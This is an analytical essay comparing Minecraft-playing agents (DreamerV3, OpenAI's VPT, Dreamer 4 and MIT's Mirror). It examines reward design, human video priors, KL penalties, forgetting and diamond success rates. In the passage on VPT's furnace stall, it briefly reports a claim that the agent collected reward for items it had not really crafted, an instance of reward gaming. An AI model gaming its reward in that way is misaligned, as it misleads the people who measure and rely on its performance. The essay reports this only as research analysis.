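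Hafner and colleagues sped up block breaking, arguing that learning to keep one button pressed isn't central to what makes Minecraft an interesting challenge. This is reasonable for testing a general algorithm, but the change matters a great deal if the aim is to find out what human data contribute, because holding the button down is one of the first things an agent can learn from people. They say they followed Kanitscheider and colleagues in this, though the 2021 paper instead describes repeating the attack action. With either aid, the agent doesn't have to learn to hold the button down.

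Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues trained ten DreamerV3 agents for 100 million steps each, along with agents using three established RL algorithms, PPO, IMPALA and Rainbow. All of the DreamerV3 agents found a diamond during training. None of the others did, although some made an iron pickaxe. The 2024 revision of *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) gives average returns at the end of training of 9.1 for DreamerV3, 7.1 for IMPALA, 6.3 for Rainbow and 5.1 for PPO. Each of the twelve items is worth one point, so DreamerV3 averaged about nine items per episode.

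The differences between the algorithms suggest that the theory should consider how much an agent learns from each success as well as how often it samples one. All four kinds of agent started with near-random actions, had the same reward scheme and took the same number of steps, yet they stalled at different items. In these experiments, DreamerV3 trained on each recorded step about 32 times on average and also used it as a starting point for imagined sequences, while PPO went over each batch of experience three times and then discarded it.

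The comparison gives every algorithm the same number of game steps, not the same computing time, which favors DreamerV3. By the *Nature* paper's estimate, PPO runs about ten times faster unless the game itself is the bottleneck. On the other hand, the researchers tuned IMPALA and Rainbow for Minecraft but used DreamerV3's default settings.

### Diamonds per agent and diamonds per episode

All DreamerV3 agents found a diamond at some point during training, but this doesn't mean that the trained agents find one reliably. At the end of training, DreamerV3 got a diamond in 0.4% of episodes, or one in 250, according to Hafner and colleagues. Even at that rate, an agent has a 98% chance of finding at least one diamond in 1,000 episodes, and a training run of 100 million steps contains at least 2,700.

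In the original version of the paper, from January 2023, Hafner and colleagues trained 40 agents for 100 million steps each, and 24 of them found at least one diamond. The first diamond came after 29 million steps. The 40 agents found diamonds in only 50 episodes, and the most successful agent did so in six. In later versions, which used a revised algorithm, the share of agents that ever found a diamond rose from 60% to 100%, but the agents were still far from playing reliably.

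For comparison, the human players in Baker and colleagues' study got diamonds in 15% of episodes under harder conditions, and the MineRL winner WinOrGoHome got 21 diamonds in 100 episodes after training on about 25 times as many frames as DreamerV3. DreamerV3 is notable for getting diamonds at all with the same settings it used for Atari and simulated robots, on one GPU in about nine days, rather than for its success rate.

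Hafner told Scientific American (2025) that the agent needs around nine days of continuous play to find at least one diamond. This matches the time a full training run took on the GPU, but the run used 64 copies of the game in parallel. At 20 steps per second, 100 million steps come to 58 days of play. (The *Nature* paper gives about 100 days, which doesn't fit the step rate.)

The results also cover only part of what sustained goal-directed behavior involves. DreamerV3 learns to complete long chains of dependent steps without any earlier exposure to human behavior. But the experiment doesn't test whether the agent can recover from death, which ends the episode, or whether it can find another route to an item when the usual one is blocked.

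### Learning to predict without reward

DreamerV3 learns from scratch, but it learns from its observations as well as from reward. Hafner and colleagues compared these sources on 14 tasks by removing one learning signal at a time from the world model. Performance fell much more when errors in reconstructing the observations no longer shaped the model's internal representations than when errors in predicting reward and value no longer did. The reward and value signals helped further on some of the tasks.

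DreamerV3's world model learns mostly by predicting what the agent will see, much as a language model learns by predicting text. But it learns from the agent's own play instead of human records, and it learns how the game responds rather than a tendency to act in a certain way. Reward still trains the actor. The reported result is an average over varied tasks, so it doesn't establish how much of the performance in Minecraft depends on reconstruction. It does suggest that the usual contrast between pretraining and RL is too simple, because an agent can learn a great deal by prediction without any human data.

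A good world model still doesn't ensure that an agent finds the first reward. The 2024 revision includes results on BSuite, a collection of small diagnostic tests. In one, Deep Sea, the agent must make a long series of correct moves before it discovers any large reward. DreamerV3 scored 0.00, while Bootstrapped DQN, a method designed for such exploration, scored 1.00. Across the exploration tests, the scores were 0.01 and 0.68. DreamerV3 explores by varying its actions and predicts well only what it has already encountered, so it would be unlikely to find a diamond if that were the only reward.

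### Human knowledge in the list of rewards

Hafner and colleagues describe DreamerV3 as, to their knowledge, the first algorithm to collect diamonds from scratch "without human data or curricula". But someone who knew how to get a diamond wrote the list of rewards. Of the game's more than 400 kinds of item, the list includes only the 12 that lead to the diamond.

Their wording makes sense given the work they compare DreamerV3 with. Baker and colleagues used recordings of people, and Kanitscheider and colleagues changed the bonus and the choice of targets as the agent improved. DreamerV3 had neither, and its reward list stayed the same throughout training. The researchers took the list from the MineRL competition rather than inventing it to suit their algorithm, but they gave every item the same reward, while the competition had given larger rewards for later items. They also point out that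 the agent has to work out for itself that it needs several of some items. The three other algorithms received the same rewards and never found a diamond, so the list doesn't make the task easy.

These points support the claim in the narrow sense that "human data" means recorded play and "curriculum" means a schedule of training tasks. They don't show that the agent learned without human knowledge. The list contains no instructions for getting any item, and it doesn't need to specify the order because the game enforces it, leaving only the early rewards within reach at first. The fixed list therefore partly functions as a curriculum, even though nobody schedules the tasks.

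We don't know how much this knowledge contributes, because all the Minecraft runs in these papers used the milestone list. The 2021 experiment gives a partial answer, since its bonus covered 107 items, most of them unrelated to diamonds, and the number of learned items still more than doubled. Perhaps an agent doesn't need to know which items are on the route to the diamond, as long as it is rewarded for each new kind of item. One could test this with three DreamerV3 runs: one with a point for the first copy of every item in the game, one with the 12 milestones, and one with a reward for the diamond alone. If the first run reached diamonds about as often as the second, the specific knowledge in the list would matter little. Somebody would still have to decide that new items are worth having, but this is a much weaker hint than the milestone list.

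Human judgment also went into the 25 actions, the crafting shortcuts and the faster block breaking. Hafner and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend their environment for simple experiments, and the mouse and keyboard version for work with human data. So DreamerV3 shows that an agent can learn the sequence of items from milestone rewards without copying people, provided that someone makes the individual steps easy to discover by chance. To test whether reward alone could teach an agent to use the native interface, Baker and colleagues started one of their own runs from random weights. Dreamer 4 uses that interface, but Hafner and colleagues trained it entirely on recordings of human players.

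## Turning the human prior on and off: the Video PreTraining ablations

OpenAI's Video PreTraining project provides the most direct evidence of what human play contributes. Baker and colleagues trained several agents on the same reward with the same algorithm, but started them from different weights. A comparison that removes one part of a system to see how it does without it is called an ablation. All the agents used the native human interface, with its crafting menus and normal block breaking. The run that began from random weights therefore tests whether reinforcement learning can work from scratch without the simplifications DreamerV3 relied on.

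### Recovering actions from video

Behavioral cloning needs a record of what the player pressed at each moment, but online videos show only the screen. Baker and colleagues therefore trained an inverse dynamics model, a network that infers from a stretch of video which keys and mouse movements produced it. They trained it on 1,962 hours of play by contractors, who earned $20 an hour and used a version of the game that logged their input. On recordings outside the training set, the model predicted 90.6% of keypresses correctly and accounted for 97% of the variation in mouse movement.

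Inferring a past action is easier than predicting the next one because later frames show the action's effect. A cloned policy estimates p(a_t | o_1, …, o_t), the next action given the screen so far. An inverse dynamics model estimates p(a_t | o_1, …, o_T), where T is later than t. Suppose a player with two logs stands in front of a tree. They might keep chopping, open the inventory to make planks or leave to look for sheep, depending on a plan that the screen may not reveal. But if the inventory appears in the next frame, the player almost certainly just pressed the E key. The inverse model only has to learn how the game responds to input, which is the same for every player, while a cloned policy has to learn what people want. When Baker and colleagues trained both on the same recordings, the inverse model was about a hundred times as data-efficient.

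They then searched the web for phrases like "minecraft survival for beginners" and found about 270,000 hours of video. After discarding other game modes and segments with logos or a picture of the player's face, they had about 70,000 hours. The inverse model labeled this video with actions. Baker and colleagues then trained a network with half a billion weights to predict the labels by behavioral cloning, which took nine days on 720 GPUs. They call this network the foundation model.

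To test whether label errors would ruin the imitation, the team trained inverse models on smaller amounts of contractor play, labeled the same videos with each, and cloned a new agent from each set of labels. Agents crafted nothing unless the inverse model had trained on at least 10 hours of recordings, and they hardly improved beyond 100 hours, which costs about $2,000 to collect. Nearly all the human behavior in the system therefore came from people who had put their videos online for other reasons.

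The foundation model, however, is idle less often than the people it learned from. People press nothing in 35% of frames, because they are waiting for something or have stepped away. Early cloned models were idle far more often, in many cases more than 95% of the time, so the researchers removed idle frames from the data.

### The imitator before any reward

Baker and colleagues let the foundation model play 2,500 one-hour episodes. It chopped trees, made planks and sticks, swam, hunted animals, ate mushrooms and took items from village chests. It also learned to climb by repeatedly jumping and placing a block under itself. But it made only 0.19 crafting tables per hour, compared with 5.44 for the contractors, and got no further along the item sequence.

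Hafner and colleagues later ran their own test of the pretrained model over 1,000 episodes for the Dreamer 4 paper. It got a log in 82% of episodes, planks in 31% and a crafting table in 1.7%, and it never made a wooden pickaxe. The theory predicted roughly this, since a cloned agent with no reward should do a little of everything that players do. Each item also depends on the one before, so an agent that fails at the early crafting rarely reaches the situations where players in the videos make pickaxes.

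The model's behavior before fine-tuning is a poor guide to what it has learned. Its item counts stopped improving about a third of the way through training, but when the researchers gave snapshots from different stages a little more cloning on narrower data, the later snapshots did better. Before the additional cloning, a version with 71 million weights also crafted more than the half-billion one, but afterward the larger version crafted more. Baker and colleagues suspect that the larger network had become tuned to visual quirks of web video, and that a few steps of further training corrected this.

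### Cloning narrower recordings

The additional cloning used two datasets. The early-game set is about 3,000 hours of the web video. The team selected videos with phrases such as "episode 1" and "new world" in the accompanying text and kept only the first five minutes of each. The house-building set is 420 hours of play in which contractors had 10 minutes to build a simple house from wood, dirt and sand. The table gives the increase over the foundation model.

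| | After early-game video | After house-building play |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | 4.3 times | 7 times |
| Planks | 6.1 times | 59 times |
| Crafting tables | 2.5 times | 213 times |
| All crafting | 5.5 times | 59 times |
| New kinds of item | none | wooden tools, cobblestone, stone tools |

The factor of 213 is hard to reconcile with the earlier figures. Multiplying it by 0.19 would give about 40 crafting tables an hour, over seven times the contractors' rate. Either the model made far more tables than it needed or the two numbers have different baselines. The new items are safer evidence because the foundation model never made any tools.

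A network trained from random weights on the house-building recordings alone did far worse at these skills than the fine-tuned foundation model. Baker and colleagues also varied the amount of pretraining data from one hour to the full 70,000 before fine-tuning on the house-building recordings, and stone tools appeared only at the top of the range. The largest dataset was also paired with the largest network, so the amount of data may not be the only cause of that result. Still, a few hundred hours of focused play seem to have brought out skills that the network had picked up from a much larger and messier collection.

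### Four reinforcement-learning runs

In the reinforcement learning runs, each episode started in a new world and lasted 10 minutes, or 12,000 frames, and the agent had to craft a diamond pickaxe. To save computing power, the team used a network with 248 million weights. They trained it with phasic policy gradient, a relative of the PPO method that Hafner and colleagues later compared with DreamerV3. Training ran for about 1.3 million episodes according to the main text, or 1.4 million according to the appendix, and took six days on 80 GPUs and 56,719 CPUs. The agent played for about 25 years of game time in total, roughly three times the length of the pretraining video.

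Every run had the same milestone rewards. Each type of wood or stone item was worth 1 point in total, split across the number a player would need, so each of the first eight logs earned 1/8. On the same scheme, coal and torches were worth 2 points each, and iron ore, iron ingots and the iron pickaxe 4 each. Rewards up to and including the iron pickaxe add up to 24 points. After that, each diamond earned 8/3 and each diamond pickaxe 8, without limit. These rewards give more guidance than DreamerV3's, which count each item only once.

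The reward can also mislead the agent. Once the agent has made a wooden pickaxe, the quickest way for it to earn the reward for stone is to dig straight down and leave the crafting table behind. But it needs a table to make the stone pickaxe, so a player who thinks one step further picks the table up first.

| Starting weights | Added training term | Average reward | Items the agent learned to get |
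|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Entropy bonus | Almost none | Sticks now and then, logs unreliably |
| Foundation model | KL penalty | About 13 | Up to iron ore and a furnace |
| Early-game model | KL penalty | 25 | The whole sequence, including the diamond pickaxe |
| Early-game model | None | At most 4 | Logs, planks, sticks and crafting table |

The agent with the random start sometimes got sticks by breaking leaves, which takes far fewer consecutive attacks than chopping a trunk, but it never learned to collect logs reliably. This fits the calculation about 60 consecutive attacks.

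The agent that started from the foundation model reached about 13 points, roughly the value of all the wood and stone items plus the iron ore. It could build a furnace but not use it. Smelting requires opening the furnace's menu and dragging ore and fuel into the right slots, and Baker and colleagues think the foundation model was too unlikely to do this even with everything it needed in its inventory. A larger reward for the ingot would not have helped, because the agent never obtained one. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives another explanation from the VPT researchers, that the agent collected reward for items it hadn't really crafted.

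The early-game model got past the furnace, even though the additional video had not taught it to make anything new by itself. The researchers had also tried starting from the house-building model, which could already make stone tools. That agent learned faster for a while, but after 800,000 episodes the early-game agent overtook it and showed signs of smelting iron. People building a house from dirt and wood have no reason to smelt iron, so cloning them may have made the agent less likely to smelt it. This trial used a flatter reward scheme and differed in other settings from the main runs, so its results are only suggestive, but they fit the theory's claim that a prior matters because of the next step it makes reachable, which may have little to do with how far the agent gets unaided.

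### Success rates beside human players

| Item | Trained early-game agent | Contractors |
|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | over 80% | 57% |
| Diamond | almost 20% | 15% |
| Diamond pickaxe | 2.5% | 12% |

The contractors had 20 minutes, twice as long as the agent, but a caption in the paper suggests that their percentages count only what they got in the first 10. If so, the time comparison is fair, and Baker and colleagues have grounds to call the agent human-level at crafting iron pickaxes and collecting diamonds, though it had practiced this one task for decades of game time.

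The pattern changes in the last row. Four out of five players who found a diamond went on to make the pickaxe, while the agent did so about one time in eight. The pickaxe takes three diamonds, so perhaps the agent often found only one or two, or ran out of time. The reward probably doesn't explain the gap, since making a diamond pickaxe earned as much as collecting three more diamonds.

Some of the agent's behavior bears on whether it was goal-directed in the sense of the three tests. The agent went back to crafting tables it had placed earlier, explored caves, mined in efficient patterns and burned its old wooden pickaxes as fuel once it moved on to iron. It rarely used coal for smelting, though it earned points for collecting coal. Baker and colleagues observed these behaviors by watching the agent play and give no rates for them. They also don't report how often the agent rebuilt its tools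 after dying, though their environment would have allowed it to.

The training settings suggest that the prior also helped the agent persist between rewards. The discount factor was 0.999, which gives a horizon of about 50 seconds. People often take more than 10,000 actions to find a diamond after making an iron pickaxe, and a reward that far off keeps less than 0.005% of its value, so for much of the search it gives the agent almost no direction. The agent can still follow the human tendency to go down and dig with a new iron pickaxe, which the KL penalty encourages it to keep. The penalty's coefficient fell from 0.2 to about 0.027 over some 4,000 iterations, so the agent never trained entirely without it. The team ran no experiment that would confirm that the prior helped in this way.

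### Forgetting skills before they pay off

The agent without the KL penalty stopped improving after about 100,000 episodes, having learned to get only the four items that the early-game model could already make before training on reward. Baker and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. All the skills share the same weights, so an update that makes the agent better at chopping trees also changes what it would do in front of a furnace. If the agent never gets to a furnace in early training, no reward corrects the damage, and the half-learned skill from the videos may be gone by the time it has the ingredients.

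The agent trained with the KL penalty received more than six times as much reward as the agent trained without it. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty doesn't predict this. In theory, the penalty can only lower the highest reward the agent could reach, because it discourages some changes that would increase reward. In practice, the penalty helped by preserving rare skills until the agent needed them.

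Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, studied the same effect in NetHack, a dungeon game whose levels get harder as the player descends. Their starting policy, cloned from a rule-based program, scored about 5,000 points but rarely left the first level. Ordinary training on reward made it worse, and it never recovered. With a KL penalty in the same direction as Baker and colleagues', it scored over 10,000. Unlike the Minecraft team, they also started agents directly on deeper levels, and the agents with the penalty played those levels better throughout.

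The same penalty failed in two other tests, the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and a sequence of robot-arm tasks. Wołczyk and colleagues had pretrained the policy only on the later stages of each. It had not learned useful behavior for the early stages, so the penalty held it to arbitrary behavior there. Penalizing drift only in situations from the pretraining did work. The original penalty probably suits Minecraft because the human videos include so many people starting from nothing.

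Another group's paper, *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep* (2023), also found the KL penalty useful in Minecraft. Its agent fine-tunes VPT on reward for individual items by training small added modules while most of the original weights stay frozen. The penalty still mattered, so frozen weights evidently don't protect a skill if the new modules can change how the network uses them.

The original result could have an explanation other than forgetting. The run without the penalty also used a learning rate about seven times lower, the best of five that the team tried, because at the standard rate the agent didn't even learn to collect logs. Baker and colleagues suspect that the penalty prevents destructively large updates early in training, when the network that estimates future reward is still untrained because cloning trains only the policy. So the penalty may both prevent forgetting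 and limit early updates, and removing it can't separate these effects. A direct check would be to give the stalled agent a furnace, ore and fuel, and compare how often it smelts iron with how often the early-game model does.

### What the comparison isolates

In this set-up, both the prior and the reward seem necessary. The agent trained with reward from a random start made almost no progress, and the early-game model made no tools before it was trained with reward. The agent that had both made an iron pickaxe in more than four out of five episodes. The reinforcement learning runs used the same interface, reward list, algorithm and amount of practice, which removes most of the differences that make the MineRL entries and DreamerV3 hard to compare.

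The comparison between random and human-trained weights is confounded, because the random agent also had an entropy bonus instead of the KL penalty. But the agent that started from human play and had no penalty still learned to collect logs and make crafting tables, which the random agent did not. The weights are therefore the likelier cause of the difference in these first steps.

Baker and colleagues trained each agent only once to save computing power, arguing that deep learning results tend to vary little from run to run. This seems too confident for a task that depends on rare discoveries, since only some of the original DreamerV3 agents ever found a diamond. Repeated runs are unlikely to close the gap between the random agent and the rest, because the random agent is so unlikely to collect even a first log. The gap between 13 and 25 points is less certain. It depends largely on whether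 an agent happened to discover smelting, and a second agent trained from the foundation model might have discovered it.

All four runs also used milestone rewards, so the experiment doesn't show how much a prior would help if only the diamond pickaxe were rewarded. It would probably help very little, because a model that doesn't make a wooden pickaxe unaided would almost never make a diamond one by chance.

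The runs also don't show which part of the pretraining helped. The network learned from the videos to recognize trees, ore and menu slots as well as to act like a player, and both could make the first log easier to get. Baker and colleagues argue that learning to act is their method's advantage over pretraining that only teaches a network to interpret video. They could have tested this by adding an agent with pretrained vision and random actions. The run from scratch failed with one algorithm that used simple random exploration, and a method that explored better might get further with the same mouse and keyboard.

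### Skills off the diamond path

The KL penalty protected skills that the agent would eventually need for the pickaxe, but it seems to have done much less to protect the other skills learned from humans. *GROOT* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared several Minecraft agents on 30 short tasks, such as collecting seagrass, climbing a mountain and building a snow golem. Human judges watched pairs of videos and chose the one that fit the task better. Among the VPT models, the early-game version rated highest at 22.2, followed by the foundation model at 20.7 and the reward-trained agent at 19.2, each with an uncertainty of 0.8 or 0.9.

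Cai and colleagues conclude that the reward-trained agent has lost most abilities unrelated to mining diamonds. Wherever they placed it, it first went looking for trees. *Interpretability in Action (2024)*, a study of the network's internals, also describes its behavior as very consistent.

The ratings support a weaker claim. The reward-trained agent's gap to the early-game model is about two and a half times the uncertainty, but its gap to the foundation model is barely larger than the uncertainty. None of these VPT models takes instructions, so the judges scored whether their play happened to match the task. A low rating can therefore mean that the agent can no longer collect seagrass, or only that it tends to chop wood instead. One could find out by training the reward-trained agent and a comparison model on a few hours of seagrass videos, using behavioral cloning, and seeing whether the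 reward-trained agent takes longer to learn the task.

A loss of this kind is to be expected from the training. Every episode began with an empty inventory and a 10-minute limit, so time spent on anything that didn't lead to the next reward delayed it. The penalty discourages the agent from dropping human habits, but only in the situations it encounters during training, and by the end the penalty's weight had fallen to about a seventh of its original value. Outside those situations, nothing in the training encouraged the agent to keep what it had learned from the videos.

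The agent's habit of looking for trees also makes it less clear whether it is pursuing a diamond pickaxe or running through a fixed opening. In one of the 30 tasks, the agent starts in a deep cave, already holding an iron pickaxe. A player who wanted diamonds would start digging. If the agent goes looking for wood instead, it resembles the rat that keeps running to where the water used to be. Cai and colleagues don't report what it did in the cave specifically. The early steps had also always been necessary in training, so the agent had never had a reason to learn when to skip them.

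## One fixed dataset, six ways to train: the Dreamer 4 comparison

The VPT agent got diamonds only after years of in-game practice with reward. Dreamer 4, from September 2025, learned from recordings without playing the game during training, yet it got a diamond in seven of 1,000 test episodes through the same native human interface. Hafner and colleagues also trained several simpler agents, mostly on the same recordings. Comparing the agents is more informative than the diamond result, because agents next to each other in the comparison often differ in only one or two ingredients.

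The dataset is 2,541 hours of contractors playing Minecraft, which OpenAI released with VPT. It contains the video, every key press and mouse movement, and a log of events such as crafting a pickaxe. Hafner and colleagues chose this offline setting with robots in mind, since letting a half-trained robot practice in the real world is slow and can be dangerous. After training, each agent played 1,000 episodes of 60 minutes, starting with nothing in a new random world.

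### Three phases of training

In the first phase, Dreamer 4 learns a world model from the recordings. One network, with 400 million weights, compresses each video frame into a short code. A larger network, with 1.6 billion weights, learns to predict the next code from the earlier ones and the player's actions. During training, the researchers mix the true code z_1 with random noise z_0,

z_τ = (1 − τ) z_0 + τ z_1

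and the network has to recover z_1. The number τ is the share of true signal, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a clean code. To generate a new frame, the model starts from noise and cleans it up in four steps, which is fast enough for a person to play inside the model in real time. It can look back over 192 frames, or 9.6 seconds.

In the second phase, the network gets a task as an extra input and learns to predict what the player did next and whether the task succeeded. There are 20 tasks, such as mining a log, placing a crafting table or mining a diamond. The reward comes from the event log and is positive only when the player completes the task. Half of the training clips are random, and the other half end in a completed task. The policy trains only on the successful clips. Video prediction trains only on the random ones, because a world model that also trained on the successful clips would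 predict success whatever the agent did. The researchers also block the task from influencing the predicted video, because otherwise the model might learn to predict diamonds just because the task is to mine them.

The third phase is imagination training. The policy and the world model continue moments from the recordings together, and the reward predictor scores the results. The large network stays frozen, and only the small networks that choose actions and estimate future reward change. The policy minimizes

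L(π) = −(α/|D⁺|) Σ ln π(a|s) + ((1 − α)/|D⁻|) Σ ln π(a|s) + (β/N) Σ KL(π‖π_prior)

D⁺ contains the imagined moments that turned out at least as well as the value estimate, and D⁻ contains the rest. The first term sums over D⁺ and makes the actions there more likely, while the second sums over D⁻ and makes the actions there less likely. With α at 0.5, the two sets have equal weight whatever their sizes, so a few successes count as much as thousands of failures. The third term sums over all N moments and is a KL penalty, weighted by β = 0.3, for moving away from π_prior, a frozen copy of the cloned policy.

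### Six agents, 1,000 episodes each

The table gives the percentage of episodes in which each agent got an item.

| Agent | Stick | Wooden pickaxe | Stone pickaxe | Iron ore | Iron ingot | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPT, fine-tuned on early-game video | 52.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Cloning from random weights, no task input | 62.4 | 33.8 | 8.8 | 3.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
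| Cloning from random weights, task input | 95.0 | 86.5 | 53.8 | 26.5 | 4.3 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Cloning from Gemma 3 | 97.7 | 94.1 | 76.7 | 46.3 | 22.5 | 11.2 | 0.0 |
| Cloning from the world model | 98.9 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 62.9 | 27.8 | 16.9 | 0.0 |
| Dreamer 4, with imagination training | 98.7 | 96.6 | 90.1 | 66.7 | 39.5 | 29.0 | 0.7 |

Hafner and colleagues call VPT and the plain cloning agent directly comparable because neither takes a task as input. The cloning agent, trained from random weights to imitate the contractors, made a crafting table in 64% of episodes, compared with 5% for VPT. VPT got logs more often (84% compared with 71%). It got its few pieces of iron by luck, for example from treasure chests.

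But these two agents differ in many ways. VPT learned from web video with inferred actions, while the other agent learned from recorded actions in clips that end in success. The other agent sees images of 640 by 360 pixels, compared with 128 by 128 for VPT, which might help it put items in the right menu slots. The choice of VPT model also matters. Hafner and colleagues write that the VPT paper presents two cloned policies. They test both and report the better one in their main comparison. They left out the house-building model, which could make stone tools and would probably have scored above zero in the columns where the early-game model failed. So the first two rows don't show that a few thousand hours of clean recordings beat a large collection of web video in general.

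**Adding the task input.** The next agent trains on the same clips, with a label for the task each clip accomplishes, and in the game it receives one task after another. Its success rate for the stone pickaxe is 54%, compared with 9% without the task input. This is one of the larger gains in the table, and it comes from information the experimenters provide during the test.

**Starting from Gemma 3.** The researchers took Gemma 3, a Google model trained on large amounts of text and images, and fine-tuned it to output Minecraft actions. The resulting agent made an iron pickaxe in 11% of episodes, compared with 0.6% for the agent that started from random weights. Gemma's training text may well have included instructions for making an iron pickaxe, but the task sequence already gives the order of the steps, so its advantage more likely comes from recognizing what is on the screen. The comparison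 can't confirm this, and the two agents may also differ in size and architecture.

**Starting from the world model.** The policy starts from a network that has learned to predict Minecraft video. It made an iron pickaxe in 17% of episodes and beat the Gemma agent at every item, though Gemma had trained on far more data with far more computing power. The most relevant comparison is with cloning from random weights, which succeeded in 0.6% of episodes. That comparison is imperfect because the world model trained on all the recordings, while the agent cloned from random weights saw only the successful clips.

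The VPT experiments couldn't separate learning to see from learning to act, and this result bears on that question. Dreamer 4's first phase teaches the network how the screen changes after an action, not which action a person would choose. The resulting representation helped a great deal when combined with behavioral cloning. Some of the apparent benefit of a human behavioral prior may therefore come from understanding the game.

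**Adding imagination training.** The last two rows make the cleanest comparison because imagination training changed only the small policy network. Success rates for early items hardly changed, but the rate rose by a factor of 1.4 for ingots and 1.7 for iron pickaxes. This fits the theory's prediction that reward brings the largest proportional gains late in the sequence, although the early items were already too close to 100% to improve much. In successful episodes, the average time to get an iron pickaxe also fell from 17.0 to 13.3 minutes, as one would expect from training on discounted reward.

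### What seven diamonds can show

Seven successes in 1,000 episodes are consistent with a true diamond rate between 0.3% and 1.4%. The agent without imagination training found no diamonds, and a gap of seven to zero would be unusual if both agents had the same rate.

It is less clear that imagination training made the agent better at looking for diamonds. The full agent had an iron pickaxe in about 290 episodes and the cloned agent in 169, so the full agent had more chances to find one. The full agent found all seven diamonds, which would happen about 4% of the time if they were distributed at random over these episodes. This is weak evidence of better searching. Even with an iron pickaxe, the full agent found a diamond only about one time in 40.

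People still do much better than the agent. The contractors in Baker and colleagues' study found diamonds about 20 times as often, in a third of the time or less. Hafner called the agent "still far from human-level play" on X, according to InfoQ (2025).

The results also ease the worry that imagination training might teach the policy to exploit errors in the world model. The model does make errors. A person playing inside it could complete 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or placing a boat, but inventory items sometimes blurred or turned into something else. Hafner and colleagues say on their project page that the reward predictor is accurate even in imagined scenes, but they give no figures. If the policy had mainly learned to exploit such errors, it should have done worse in the real game, but it did better. We don't know how much the KL penalty contributed to this, because the researchers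 didn't train an agent in imagination without it.

### Who decides the order of the steps

In the tests, the experimenters give the agents with a task input a fixed list of 25 prompts, each with a target count, so these agents don't have to work out what to do next. The first prompts are to mine 10 logs, then craft 20 planks, then craft and place a table, and the last is to mine diamonds for the rest of the episode. The list includes planning that a new player wouldn't know to do, such as collecting enough wood at the start and making a new crafting table at each of three stages instead of going back for the old one.

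The list omits some steps the agent has to take. It goes straight from crafting a furnace to crafting three iron ingots, but the agent also has to place the furnace, open its menu and find fuel. Mining coal is one of the 20 training tasks, but it isn't on the list.

A seventh agent in the paper's appendix shows how much the tasks matter. It starts from the world model but has no task input. Together with three agents from the table, it allows a comparison in which the two ingredients vary separately:

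| Starting weights | Task input | Stone pickaxe | Iron ingot | Iron pickaxe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 8.8 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Random | Yes | 53.8 | 4.3 | 0.6 |
| World model | No | 38.4 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| World model | Yes | 89.4 | 27.8 | 16.9 |

Each ingredient helps with stone tools, but the agent makes an iron pickaxe in less than 1% of episodes unless it has both. Without a task input to tell it the goal, the agent still made a stone pickaxe in more than a third of episodes. But getting from stone to iron takes many steps, and the agent depends heavily on someone else to keep track of the plan.

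Limited memory may be part of the reason. The agent can look back only 9.6 seconds, so it can't remember that it made a furnace two minutes ago or that it still needs two ingots. It can see some of its items on the screen, but only the prompt reliably shows where it is in the plan throughout a 20-minute run.

The reward in imagination training is also limited to the current task, and it uses the same discount factor as DreamerV3, which gives the same horizon of about 17 seconds. Reward therefore makes Dreamer 4 better and faster at each task, but the agent does not learn from it that logs are worth having because they lead to a diamond. DreamerV3 had to learn something like this, since it earned no reward for its second and third logs. Hafner and colleagues conclude that Dreamer 4 learns "successful long-horizon strategies", which is hard to reconcile with a task list that already contains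 the strategy. They name automatic goal discovery as future work.

One could test this by running imagination training on the agent without a task input and rewarding it for every milestone. If that agent reached iron, the list would be convenient but not necessary. The researchers didn't report such a run.

The list also makes it hard to judge whether the agent can recover from setbacks. Episodes continue after a death, but the published list of prompts only moves forward, and an agent that has just lost its iron pickaxe would need a prompt about trees rather than diamonds. MIT researchers working on a follow-up project note that Dreamer 4's paper doesn't explain what triggers the move to the next prompt, so it is unclear what happens in this case.

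### A hundred times less data

Hafner and colleagues say that Dreamer 4 outperforms the offline version of VPT with 100 times less data, but the ratio is about 28. The figure of 100, which others have repeated, comes from dividing the 270,000 hours of web video that Baker and colleagues found by the 2,541 hours of contractor play used to train Dreamer 4. Baker and colleagues trained on only about 70,000 hours of the video.

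Comparing total hours also ignores what the data cost. Web video is free, while Dreamer 4's recordings would have cost about $50,000 at the contractors' hourly rate. VPT needed paid recordings only for its inverse dynamics model, and about 100 hours would have been nearly enough. So Dreamer 4 needs far less video in total, but it may need about 25 times as many hours of paid recordings.

Dreamer 4's world model still predicted video fairly well when Hafner and colleagues trained it on all the video but gave it the actions for only part. With 100 hours of actions, the model closed 85% of the gap between a model with no actions and one with all of them on one measure of image accuracy, and the whole gap on another. With 10 hours, it closed 53% and 75%. In a related test, the model was given no actions from two of the game's three dimensions, and its predictions there were still fairly accurate.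 These tests measured only the accuracy of the predicted video. The agents cloned their behavior from recordings with all the actions, so nobody knows how well Dreamer 4 would play with only 100 hours of them.

### Attempts to reproduce and extend the result

Open-source developers have rebuilt parts of Dreamer 4, but none has repeated its seven-diamond result, which still comes from one team's training run. The most substantial reproduction appeared in July 2026. According to Noqta's *OpenDreamer* (2026), a company blog post, it includes the training code for the world model but not yet for cloning or imagination training. *Dreamer-MC*, another Minecraft reproduction, includes only code for running a world model. *Dreamer V4 (from-scratch)* covers all the phases, including imagination training, but on a small simulated task in which the agent catches a ball in a cup.

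A stronger offline result came from MIT in October 2026. *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Mirror, an agent made of two networks. The first, a video planner, generates the next few frames of a successful game, and the second, much like VPT's inverse dynamics model, turns those frames into actions. When the team trained the second network on about 3,000 hours of contractor play, Mirror got a diamond in 5.5% of 128 episodes, nearly eight times Dreamer 4's rate.

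That is also seven episodes, so the true rate could be about 2% to 11%, and even the low end is above Dreamer 4's rate. Ryu and colleagues take this as support for dividing the work so that the planner can learn what to do from video without recorded actions. But their planner has 14 billion weights, seven times as many as Dreamer 4, and they built it on an Nvidia video model already trained on outside video. The size or the outside data could explain the gain as easily as the design.

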